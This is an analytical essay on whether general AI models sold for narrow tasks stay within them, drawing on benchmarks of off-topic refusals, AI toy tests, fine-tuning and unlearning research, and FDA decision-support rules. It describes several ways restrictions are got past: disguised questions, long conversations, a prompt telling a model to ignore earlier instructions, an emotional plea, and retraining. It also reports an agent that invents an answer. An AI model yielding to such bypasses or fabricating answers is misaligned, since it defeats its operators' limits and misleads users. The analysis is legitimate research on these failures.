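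The differences between models matter more than these averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99 percent of the disguised questions, while Flash-Lite, the lighter model in the same family, refused 37 percent. A software firm that chose the lighter model, perhaps to save money, would have a much weaker restriction with the same prompt. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best result, might eventually answer a persistent user. If each disguised question had an independent 0.8 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried a hundred would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one answer.

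Developers have released newer models since these tests, and those may do better. But anyone who downloaded one of the open-weight models in 2025 can still build a product on it.

### Better prompts and longer conversations

Lei and colleagues found that a reminder placed after the user's message often helps. One version, which tells the model to return to its system prompt before answering, raised Llama-3.3 70B's score from 54 to 95 with hardly any loss of legitimate answers. Llama still failed to refuse about 15 percent of the disguised questions. The same reminder made Gemma-3 27B, a Google model, refuse almost two thirds of the legitimate questions, and its score fell by 13 points. GPT-5 gained only about 3 points.

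The length of the system prompt also matters. With only the first of the prompt's eight paragraphs, Llama-3.3 70B refused 18 percent of the plain off-topic questions. It refused 85 percent with six paragraphs, but only 71 percent with all eight. Build B's prompt, which tells the model to sort applications and decline anything else, is more like the one-paragraph version. Its provider might improve the restriction a lot in an afternoon by writing a longer prompt, but would have to test each draft, since more text doesn't always help.

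The HR helper is the agent most like the job-application sorter. Running on Llama-3.3 70B, it refused 69 percent of the disguised questions, compared with an average of 4 percent for all 21 agents on that model. Lei and colleagues then began a new conversation with a disguised question that had already got past the model, and followed it with others. The agent then refused only 3 percent of disguised questions, and its refusals of plain ones fell from almost all to 53 percent. The effect was smaller for Qwen-3 30B, which still refused 70 percent of the disguised questions afterwards. So a recruiter who gets one off-task answer from Build B may find the next much easier to get, and a test that starts a new conversation for every question would miss this.

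An important limitation of the benchmark for hiring is that its off-topic questions are far from the agents' tasks and mostly harmless. If Build B answers a virology question, no applicant is affected. Lei and colleagues reasonably treat such answers as a sign that the provider has lost control of the product, but an exemption from hiring rules should depend on whether the tool evaluates applicants, which their results can't predict. A request to rank applicants is much closer to the permitted task than an exam question is, so a model might let it through more often. But the provider can explicitly forbid ranking, which is easier than anticipating every possible subject.

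The questions that got through also produced somewhat worse answers. In tests by Lei and colleagues, Llama-3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 83.5 percent on the original exam questions to 71.3 percent on versions disguised for the bank helper. Users who disguise their questions may therefore reach less than the bare model's full ability, though in this case what they reached was still considerable.

An agent can also leave its task when nobody is trying to make it. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes an agent whose only job is to get a colleague's approval for deleting some files. When the colleague asks something the agent's instructions don't cover, the agent invents an answer of "1-2 weeks". A recruiter who asks Build B why an application went to sales could also get an invented answer, and might read it as an assessment of the applicant.

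### AI toys that left their task

Some of the best evidence from products on sale concerns toys. A talking teddy bear has to chat about many things, so it is less narrow than a filing tool. But its maker uses similar methods to keep a general model to conversation suitable for a child.

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested three such toys for its *Toyland Report 2025* (2025). When researchers asked about sex, drugs or violence early in a conversation, all three tended to dodge the question or refer them to an adult. One of the toys was Kumma, a $99 bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Kumma often gave some information before changing the subject, and it told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches in a home. In conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, it gave sexually explicit answers and brought up further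 sexual topics itself.

The other two toys had firmer limits. Miko 3, a small robot, normally remembered nothing from one prompt to the next. This probably made it duller to talk to, but it meant a user couldn't lead it towards a forbidden topic step by step. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". Mattel's Hello Barbie, from 2015, avoided this problem by choosing each reply from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. Mattel later withdrew it after complaints about hacking and privacy, problems that scripted lines don't prevent.

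These tests don't show how often children hear such things, because the researchers were adults who raised the topics on purpose and the toys' answers varied between attempts. But Common Sense Media (2026), a US organisation that reviews media for families, found similar problems when it tested Miko 3 and two other toys. All three had guardrails, but it judged 27 percent of their outputs unsuitable for children.

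OpenAI responded by suspending FoloToy for violating its policies (Michigan Public, 2025). FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys, then announced it was gradually resuming sales after "a full week of rigorous review", according to Futurism. The fix seems to have worked. PIRG tested seven toys the following year, and Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

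Another company failed to fix its toy. Alilo, whose plastic bunny is marketed for children as young as three, promised a detailed review after PIRG's 2025 tests, but in 2026 the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers. A stuffed panda from GoLabs also gave such answers and listed ten places to look for knives. The filters in both toys became less reliable as conversations went on.

The suspension also tested contract terms, which proved hard to enforce. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that PIRG signed up as a developer with five AI companies, and only Anthropic asked how PIRG would use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy-bear chatbot on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys that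 claim to run on them. FoloToy still advertises a newer OpenAI model, although OpenAI says FoloToy's access remains revoked. FoloToy may be misstating which model it uses, or it may have opened another account.

Amazon took stronger action in December 2026. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that the company now requires brands to get approval before they sell AI toys. According to the advocacy group Fairplay, Amazon also removed toys from eight brands. These include Alilo and GoLabs, as well as Miko and Curio, which make the two toys that had done better in 2025. They also include Contixo, whose plush cat had described historical atrocities in graphic detail to NBC News testers, according to *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of "Chucky"-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026).

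On the third premise, the toy tests suggest that ordinary conversation can sometimes draw a general model off its task. Getting Kumma off its task in 2025 took no technical skill and as little as ten minutes. Whether a toy stays on task also seems to depend partly on the maker's choices, since the same group tested toys of the same kind and got very different results.

### When the wrapper adds abilities

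A wrapper can also enable a product to do things that the bare model can't. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed improvements made after a model's main training, such as tools, better prompts, scaffolds and methods for choosing the best of several answers. To compare them, it estimated how much more training compute a developer would have needed for the same gain on a benchmark. Most of the improvements were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold.

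A test based on training compute doesn't capture such gains. The model with 8 billion parameters took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If a scaffold improved its results on a benchmark as much as twenty times the training compute would have, the product would perform on that benchmark like one built on a model trained with 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the line at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but the model's official figure would still be 7.2 × 10²³. The equivalence applies only to that benchmark, so the product wouldn't match the larger model at everything. The 2023 multiples may also not apply to current models, since developers now train many of them to use tools and reason at length without a special scaffold.

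A more recent example comes from Naik and colleagues, who set out to make agents safer rather than more capable. When their checking software found a problem with a proposed action, it sent the model a description of the problem and let it try again. This recovered 19.9 percent of failures without changing the model's weights. The false positive rate was only 0.5 percent, so the software rarely disrupted agents that were already acting correctly. The best configuration handled 74.8 percent of the scenarios correctly. Adding tools doesn't automatically make an agent better, since accuracy in the experiment fell as the number of available tools grew, and it also fell as tasks needed more steps.

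A scaffold would mainly change the scale at which the job-application sorter can work. Build B can compare ten CVs that a recruiter has pasted into the window. If the provider connects it to the employer's applicant database and adds software that runs the same comparison repeatedly, it could score several thousand people overnight and store the results. The model can already judge a CV, but screening every applicant is only realistic with these additions.

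### Why test results go out of date

Testing the bare model would suggest that Build A gives recruiters rankings, which they can hardly get from it, and would miss what Build B could do with a database. Testing the finished product avoids both errors, but only for the configuration tested. Kumma's owners could choose a different model through a web page. When PIRG's researchers switched the bear from GPT-4o to a model from the French company Mistral, it gave an especially detailed explanation of how to light a match, which a test of the default setting would have missed.

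Turning on a model's "thinking" mode, in which it works through a problem before it answers, can also change how often it refuses off-topic questions. Lei and colleagues tested Qwen-3 models with and without this mode. Thinking lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's refusals of plain off-topic questions from 97 to 38 percent, but raised the 30-billion-parameter model's refusals of disguised ones from 24 to 93 percent. A provider that turned on thinking to sort applications more accurately therefore couldn't predict from one model's results how well another would stay on task.

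Test results can also go out of date. PIRG's 2025 results for Kumma no longer described the bear a year later, because FoloToy had improved its restrictions. A product can also get worse without any visible change, for instance if the provider shortens its system prompt to save money or the supplier replaces the model. The provider knows about its own edits and may learn of a new model from its supplier, but an employer that relied on a test from the product's launch would usually know about neither.

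## Whether specialising a model removes its other abilities

The employer holds the weights of Build C, so only the fine-tuning can keep that version of the job-application sorter to its task. The second premise of the argument against narrow exemptions is that a general model sold for one task keeps its other abilities. That premise is false for Build C if the fine-tuning removed the model's ability to rank applicants. If the fine-tuning only taught the model to answer with a department, the premise is true and the ability may be easy to recover.

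### What fine-tuning changes

Most of a language model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. The model turns text into lists of numbers and multiplies them by one matrix after another. Each step of fine-tuning uses some examples, such as applications labelled with their correct departments, and shifts the weights slightly to make the right answers more probable. After many steps, a matrix W has become W + ΔW, where ΔW is the sum of the shifts.

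In full fine-tuning, every number in W can change. Many developers use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It leaves W alone and trains a small addition:

W' = W + BA

B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. The developer chooses how thin they are, and this number is the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and an addition of rank 16:

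- W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 values, about 16.8 million
- B and A together have (4,096 × 16) + (16 × 4,096) = 131,072 values

The developer therefore trains less than 1 percent as many numbers. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W, so the product can be added to W, but it can change W's output in only 16 independent directions. B starts as all zeros, so the model is unchanged when fine-tuning begins. Hu and colleagues produced additions of only 35 megabytes for GPT-3, which takes up 350 gigabytes.

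If the provider of Build C delivers the addition, BA, as a separate file, the employer's staff can recover the original general model exactly by not loading that file. If the provider instead merges BA into W and delivers only the sum, the staff can't subtract BA without knowing what it was. But Build C starts from an open-weight model, so anyone who finds out which one can download the original.

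Low-rank fine-tuning also usually causes a model to forget less of what it could do before. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found this by comparing the two methods on models that had learned the new task equally well, though with some settings low-rank fine-tuning caused more forgetting. The forgetting was concentrated in a few strong directions that the original matrices did not contain. When the researchers weakened those directions, the model recovered much of its earlier skill at predicting ordinary text and lost very little at its new task. Finding the directions requires the original weights for comparison, so this isn't a practical way for an employer to recover lost abilities. The result suggests that much of the apparent loss was interference from a small part of the update.

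### Three senses of "reversible"

People who call fine-tuning reversible can mean different things. They may mean that the old weights can be restored, either by removing a separate addition or by downloading the original. Anyone who has the files can always do this, but it doesn't show what the fine-tuned model can do. A defender of the exemption could also fairly say that an employer who downloads a public model to rank applicants isn't using Build C.

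They may instead mean that the fine-tuned model regains the ability after a little retraining. A tester can judge how little only by also retraining a control, a similar model that never had the ability. If Build C needs 50 examples to learn to rank applicants and the control needs 5,000, Build C probably still had most of the ability.

Or they may mean that a different prompt is enough. This is the easiest method, since it requires access to the model but no training or technical skill. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which Kotha and colleagues restored lost abilities with a different prompt, and Zheng and colleagues did so by briefly training the model on a few old examples.

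### A thin layer over intact abilities

The best-known evidence that fine-tuning leaves old abilities in place comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They worked mostly with small models and artificial tasks, because nobody knows exactly which abilities a commercial model has. In their main experiment, they trained a model to count how often a given letter, usually *a*, occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count only *b*. In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

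After this training, some of the models did badly when asked to count *a*. Jain and colleagues tested whether the old ability was still there. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal signals, and it could often still recover the number of *a*s. The model was still computing the old answer but not giving it. They also deleted neurons. Removing just 5 to 15 of them made the model better at counting *a* and worse at counting *b*, as one would expect if those neurons had been converting the old answer into the new one. They call such a small learned conversion a "wrapper", though it is part of the model's weights, unlike a product's system prompt or filter.

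Finally, they retrained the models to count *a*. Accuracy returned within 100 to 1,000 steps in models whose original training had included plenty of practice with *b*, and in about 3,000 steps in those that had very little. A control that had learned only to count *b* took 4,500 steps and needed a higher learning rate (the size of each shift in the weights). The fine-tuned models therefore always learned faster than the control, but the advantage was modest for those with little original practice with *b*.

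The researchers also tried this on models that write short children's stories. The models had learned to include plot twists, and the researchers used three variants of fine-tuning to make them stop. They then trained the models to write twists again and used a classifier to count the stories that contained one. The table gives results for the higher of two learning rates.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
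|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering with randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering with "mix and match" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control that had never seen twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The model in the second row is the most informative. It started at 12 percent, the same as the control, so by this measure fine-tuning had worked as well as never teaching it twists. After 30 steps of further training, it was well ahead of the control. But the control caught up by 3,000 steps, so a regulator who allowed the tester that much training would see no difference between them.

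Jain and colleagues chose to study gentle fine-tuning, with learning rates ten to a hundred times lower than in the original training. Such rates are common in practice, but at the higher of the two they tested, the probes sometimes found less of the old ability. Their models were also tiny, and counting letters is very different from judging a CV. Their results support a general expectation that light fine-tuning hides abilities, but don't show that it always does. Jain and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning for an unrelated task can weaken a model's safeguards, and later researchers have repeatedly found such safeguards fragile.

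### When hidden abilities really erode

More recent work has found that fine-tuned models do eventually lose their old abilities, but long after they stop showing them. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained models on an artificial language with known grammar rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of those rules. The models soon stopped using the other half on their own, but when a passage contained one of the missing rules, they still interpreted it correctly and used it to predict what came next. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

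Luo and colleagues explain the gap by two different processes. The training examples push consistently against using the deleted rules, so the model's behaviour changes quickly. Nothing pushes consistently against understanding them. That ability decays because each step also moves the weights a little at random, and the random movements slowly add up. If η is the learning rate, the number of steps each process takes is roughly:

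- steps until the behaviour stops ∝ 1/η
- steps until the understanding erodes ∝ 1/η²

A developer who divides the learning rate by ten therefore needs about ten times as many steps to suppress the behaviour, but about a hundred times as many to erode the ability underlying it. Gentler fine-tuning thus makes the underlying ability last longer relative to the visible behaviour, which fits what Jain and colleagues saw. Developers can also deliberately preserve the ability throughout training by penalising movement away from the original weights, or destroy it sooner by using weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights towards zero.

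Luo and colleagues found the same thing with real languages when they trained a small model on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before the hundredth step, but its internal handling of French began to deteriorate only after that. It recovered French immediately if they reintroduced the language before this deterioration began, but relearning was much harder afterwards. They found a similar gap only in some cases with two larger models for writing code.

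To find out which side of this line Build C falls on, its provider would have to retrain the model and see how fast the ability returns. Training once on 5,000 applications in batches of 16 would take about 313 steps, but the provider can't compare that number with the hundred steps in the French experiment, because step counts don't carry over between models of different sizes and learning rates.

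Palit and colleagues found a similar split in a model's memory for facts. They taught OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, new facts about invented people. Its recall of old facts collapsed, then recovered as it learned the new ones, even though the old facts never appeared in the new training data. After that, recall slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products, recall of the old facts did not recover by itself, but removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of them. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

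Palit and colleagues' explanation is that the new answers all came from one region of the model's vocabulary, so the training moved everything the model knew towards that region. The old facts were still distinct from one another, but the new answers now ranked above them. Only the slow later decline was real erasure. Something similar could plausibly happen in Build C, because its training answers are also highly concentrated, consisting of just five department labels. However, Palit and colleagues studied recall in one pretrained model and did not test classification.

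A single test after fine-tuning can't show whether a model has lost an ability or still has it but fails to use it. Restoring the old abilities also doesn't always require giving up the new one. The method in *HyperRepair* (2026) keeps the fine-tuned weights frozen and adds a repair pathway beside them, which aims to restore general abilities while preserving the specialised skill.

### Whether a model can be narrow throughout

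A provider could avoid having to remove a model's other abilities by building one that never had them. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, investigated why this can be difficult. One reason is that a narrow skill may depend on simpler skills that the model learns more easily from broader training.

The researchers demonstrated this with strings of ones and zeros. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to tell whether the number of ones in four particular positions was odd or even. In the compound task, it had to do the same for all sixteen positions together. The researchers trained 40 networks on the compound task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. When they trained 40 on all five tasks, 27 learned the compound one. A network that can already solve the four simple tasks only has to combine four values, which is far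 easier than finding a pattern in sixteen.

Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad body of text. How far their result applies to the sorter depends on how accurate the sorter has to be. A firm could train a conventional text classifier from scratch on its few thousand filed applications, and the classifier would probably sort the obvious ones correctly. It might do worse with a CV that describes accounting work without using any of the usual words, because recognising that takes wider knowledge of language. The firm would lose some accuracy, but the model would have no other abilities to recover.

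Another approach is to start with a general model and remove everything the task doesn't need. This is difficult because training doesn't necessarily put each skill in its own set of neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of tasks, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family. Often they could still recover some of the other family's skill with a little retraining. The two skills were more entangled in some networks than in others, even when the networks differed only in their random starting point. An extra round of training that penalised unnecessary connections separated the skills, and the researchers could then no longer recover the unwanted one, regardless of how many neurons they removed.

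They then compared three ways of making a small model for one job, which in the largest comparison was predicting Python code. They trained a small model from scratch, distilled one by training it to imitate a larger model's outputs, and pruned an existing model, Llama-3.2-1B, then retrained what was left. Pruning needed much less data than the other two methods to reach the same performance at a given size. Pruning components at random worked about as well as pruning those that seemed least relevant to Python. That would be hard to explain if the model had separate Python and non-Python parts that their method could find.

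The comparison did not include tests of whether the pruned models could still do anything besides Python, so it shows how to make a specialised model small and efficient, but not whether the model is narrow. A provider that prunes Build C to half its size and advertises it as specialised may still be selling a model that can rank applicants.

### Unlearning and distillation

Unlearning methods try to remove a chosen ability from a trained model while keeping the rest. The usual approach is to train the model to do badly on examples of the unwanted ability and well on everything else. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested the best result such training could achieve. They took a small model that could use English and Korean and trained it to imitate a second model whose training data contained only English. After this training, the two gave almost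 identical outputs, including on Korean text. But when the researchers then trained both on Korean, the first model learned it much faster.

This complicates any exemption that relies on testing outputs. A tester could hardly tell the two models apart by asking questions, and only retraining showed that one still had most of what it needed for Korean while the other didn't.

They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only one. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. It had picked up the visible behaviour without the hidden ability, because it had no old weights in which Korean could remain. This suggested a practical method in which a developer uses ordinary unlearning to suppress an ability, then distils the result into a fresh network. In tests with language and arithmetic, models made this way resisted relearning much better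 than models that had only been through unlearning.

Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a version that only partly erases the old one before distilling:

starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

The developer chooses α, which ranges from 0, where the old weights are unchanged, to 1, where none of them remain, and β sets the strength of the noise. Higher values of α made the removal of abilities more durable but required more training to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent of the compute. The developer also had to label only 0.01 percent of the original training data.

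For a firm that sells recruitment software, 60 percent of the cost of training a model is still far too much. If that proportion held for an 8-billion-parameter model, the firm would also exceed the European Commission's one-third compute threshold for modifiers. Thoroughly removing an ability could then make the firm the legal provider of a general-purpose model, while only hiding it would not. The method makes more sense for large developers, who already distil their models to make them cheaper to run and could do the unlearning before that step.

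The experiments leave some doubt about how well the method works on larger models. The English and Korean model had only 100 million parameters. When Lee and colleagues used a weaker setting on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion, it again resisted relearning better than with unlearning alone, but its score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88 percent on average. They attribute the drop to too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015 percent as much text as Google originally used.

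*DUET* (2026) tests a related method against prompts, with the aim of making a model stop answering questions about Harry Potter. A carefully written instruction placed before each question reduced the model's score on those questions from 40 to 4.5, but a user prompt telling the model to ignore earlier instructions raised it back to 37.6. When the researchers trained the model to behave as if the instruction were there, it scored 6.0, and the same prompt raised the score only to 7.3. So training a restriction into the weights can protect it from a prompt that defeats a written instruction. This result concerns only the third sense of "reversible", and one simple prompt is a weak test even of that.

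### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

The strongest evidence that a model can durably lack certain knowledge comes from leaving that knowledge out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of the models, they first removed documents about certain biology topics, chosen as a relatively harmless stand-in for knowledge that could help with weapons. They flagged suspicious documents by keyword and, in one version, used a classifier to choose which of these to keep. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation required and had no measurable effect on the models' other abilities.

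The filtered models knew little about the excluded topics and were slow to learn them. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about those topics, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

This is far better than anything fine-tuning has achieved, but not permanent. The models originally learned from 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times the 300 million. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They expect the shortage of good training material to be the bigger obstacle, and note that the benchmark and data they used cost more than $200,000 to create.

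Even without retraining, the filtered models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, so they could still use facts they had not learned in training. A scaffold that lets a model search the web or a company archive could therefore supply much of what the filtering removed. A second technique, which disrupts the model's internal processing of a topic, did stop the models from using such passages, but only as long as nobody retrained them.

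O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. When other researchers filtered out toxic material, the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering probably won't remove a model's ability to rank applicants. Ranking takes ordinary reading, some idea of what jobs involve and the ability to compare two descriptions, all of which a model learns from many kinds of text. The sorter also needs the first two to recognise that a CV describes finance work.

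The other protections wouldn't help much either. The information needed to rank ten applicants is in their CVs, which the employer puts into the prompt every time. An employer with years of records of whom it interviewed and hired also has good data for retraining the model. Data filtering could make a narrow exemption credible for a product whose feared harm requires specialist knowledge, but hiring isn't a good example. Even where filtering works, it removes only what the developer chose to exclude.

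### What the maker of Build C could certify

Suppose a regulator asked the provider of Build C for a signed statement about its model's abilities. The provider could truthfully say which open-weight model it started from, how many applications it trained the model on, what learning rate it used, and whether it merged the addition into the weights. It could also report that the product, used through its own screen, returned only department labels in some number of trials.

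The provider couldn't truthfully certify that the model is unable to rank applicants, because failed attempts don't prove inability. It would also have to decide what to test. *CapTrack* (2026) reports that most studies of forgetting cover only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in real use, so lower scores on a few standard benchmarks would be poor evidence that the model had lost this ability. A model could get worse at school mathematics and still judge CVs as well as before.

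The provider could, however, report how much effort it takes to make the model rank job applications. It could hire two engineers who hadn't worked on the product, give them the weights and a day, and ask them to produce rankings that agree with an experienced recruiter's. They would try prompts first, then retrain the model on increasing numbers of ranked applications. The provider would run the same retraining on a control, ideally a model of the same size that had never seen general text, though even a simple classifier would give the regulator a useful comparison. The certificate would then state how well the model ranked applications after each amount of work, and how much of that performance the control could match.

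To make ranking harder to recover, the provider could replace the part of the model that writes text with one that only scores five departments. The employer's staff would then have to attach a new output layer to get a ranking, though they could copy one from the original model. The provider could also try heavier fine-tuning, with a higher learning rate and more steps, and test whether that helped, though it might also make the filing worse.

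If the provider instead trained a small classifier from scratch on filed applications, it could list everything the model had learned from and state that there was no general ability for anyone to bring back. An employer could still train that classifier to score applicants, but would have to supply nearly all of the skill itself. For Build C, the same test would most likely show that two engineers can get a usable ranking in well under a day, and the provider would have to include that result in an honest certificate.

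## Disputes over when medical software is a medical device

Hospitals also buy narrow tools that run on general models. Software that suggests diagnoses or treatments to doctors would normally count as a medical device, but a US exemption covers much of it. Like the AI Act's hiring exemption, it depends on what the maker intends the product for. The evidence is better than in hiring, because researchers have tested whether general models stay within the exemption, and the regulator has had to rule on a product already on sale.

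### The US exemption for decision-support software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, and many need its clearance or approval before sale. By law, a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Most general chatbots have stayed outside this definition because their developers say the chatbots aren't for medical advice.

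Congress narrowed the definition in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, a software function is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
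2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. The maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and not to rely primarily on them.

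For example, a tool can qualify if it takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from a patient's report and gives the doctor a prioritised list of treatments. A tool that reads the heart's electrical signal itself can't qualify. Tools that make recommendations to patients or their carers can't either, although the FDA leaves some of them alone under other policies.

The American exemption is stricter in form than the AI Act's, because software must meet all four of its criteria, while a hiring tool needs to meet only one of the AI Act's four conditions. But all four American criteria refer to the maker's intentions. The FDA also applies them to each function of a product separately, which works well for software with a menu but is harder with a chat window, where a doctor can ask for a summary of a guideline and then for a diagnosis. Whatever the maker intended, the health secretary can remove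 the exemption from a function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, after notice and a period for comment.

### Two models told to stay within the exemption

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether a prompt can keep a general model within these limits. Their study, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (*npj Digital Medicine*), used OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. The opening prompt told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office, that it had no FDA authorisation, and that it must therefore support a professional's judgement without directing it. The prompt ruled out specific diagnoses and treatment directives, especially for time-critical decisions.

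Each conversation then contained three requests. The first was about preventive care for a hypothetical patient, the second described an emergency, and in the third the user pleaded for help as an intern who didn't know what to do. The researchers used five clinical settings, each with its own emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. They ran each setting five times, so every percentage below is a share of 25 answers. They also repeated the procedure with a longer prompt, which added 48 examples of device and non-device software copied from the FDA's guidance.

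| Share of answers that were device-like | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, with 48 examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, with 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care (final answers) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

Both models' final answers on preventive care complied with the prompt. With the short prompt, though, Llama-3 first gave device-like advice in one of the five family medicine runs and three of the five psychiatry runs, then quickly replaced it with a refusal. A separate filter seems to have made the replacement, which would mean that the prompt alone had failed even on some routine questions.

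The prompt did much worse in emergencies, and the 48 examples didn't change the overall rates. The researchers had chosen the intern's plea in advance as a way around the prompt, but it was unnecessary in most cases. GPT-4 had already given specific diagnoses or treatments in every emergency when the user simply asked.

Unlike the questions in OffTopicEval, the forbidden requests here are close to the permitted ones, as they would be for the job-application sorter. But the comparison probably overstates the risk for Build B, because developers have good reason to train models to help when somebody may be dying and no similar reason to train them to rank job applicants.

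The sample is also small. Even if Llama-3's 25 emergency answers were independent, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 70 percent, and five runs of the same scenario aren't really independent. Weissman and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might have worked better. Theirs gave the model no alternative response for emergencies, such as telling the doctor to follow the hospital's own protocol. The researchers also didn't test any filters or fixed formats of their own.

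The study tested models from May and October 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer ones. Some of the later models in OffTopicEval followed their system prompts far more reliably, so a repeat might well find lower rates. The study is good evidence that a maker can't assume a prompt will work, but it doesn't show how often a current product would fail.

The study also doesn't show that going outside the exemption harmed anyone's care. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, although their examples of Llama-3's advice include aspirin for an opioid overdose, which aspirin doesn't treat. Much of the advice was what any bystander should do, such as calling an ambulance or giving naloxone, the standard antidote to opioids. A tool that followed the prompt perfectly would have withheld some of it. A general model's extra abilities can therefore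 be useful even when they take the product outside the exemption, which complicates the first premise of the argument against narrow exemptions.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on decision-support software on 6 January 2026 and issued another version on 29 January. The 2022 text had drawn criticism, including from the current chairman of the Senate's health committee. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics said that the agency had added conditions that arguably had no basis in the statute, and that these conditions held back new products.

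The four criteria stayed the same because they are part of the statute, but two changes affect what they mean in practice. One concerns software that gives a doctor a single recommendation. The FDA still interprets criterion 3 as covering software that offers information and options, so a specific directive fails it. But the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

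The other change concerns urgent decisions. The agency used to consider urgency under criterion 3, and now considers it only under criterion 4. According to the transcript of a March town hall for industry, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the agency's reasoning is that people rely too much on automated suggestions when they have no time to check them. The new tolerance can cover a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble, but not one that predicts it for the next 24 hours. An official added, however, that software warning of harm within 24 hours doesn't necessarily fail criterion 4. That depends on whether the doctor has time to review the basis for the warning.

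A product can therefore move between classes without changing. If a firm had been selling the antibiotic tool without clearance in December 2025, the FDA could have treated it as an unauthorised device. Since January, the agency has not intended to act against the same software, with the same model and brochure, as long as one antibiotic is the only appropriate choice. The tool is still legally a device, but the FDA has said it won't enforce the rules. It could reverse that position with another guidance document, without a vote in Congress.

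Even under the current position, it may be hard to work out whether a product built on a general model is covered, because whether only one treatment is appropriate depends on the patient. A chat-based tool that always names one drug might fall under the policy for one patient and outside it for the next, who has three reasonable options. The software in the FDA's example of a diagnostic tool handles this by presenting several possibilities unless the alternatives are highly improbable. A maker could instruct a general model to do the same, but would then rely on the model to identify correctly which cases have reasonable alternatives.

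The guidance came out after Weissman and colleagues had coded their answers, so some of that coding needs checking. The next table shows how the FDA would probably treat software whose maker intended it to give each kind of answer.

| Kind of answer | Likely treatment under the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| Several preventive options for a doctor to consider | Exempt, if the software meets the other criteria |
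| One preventive recommendation, the only appropriate one | A device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce |
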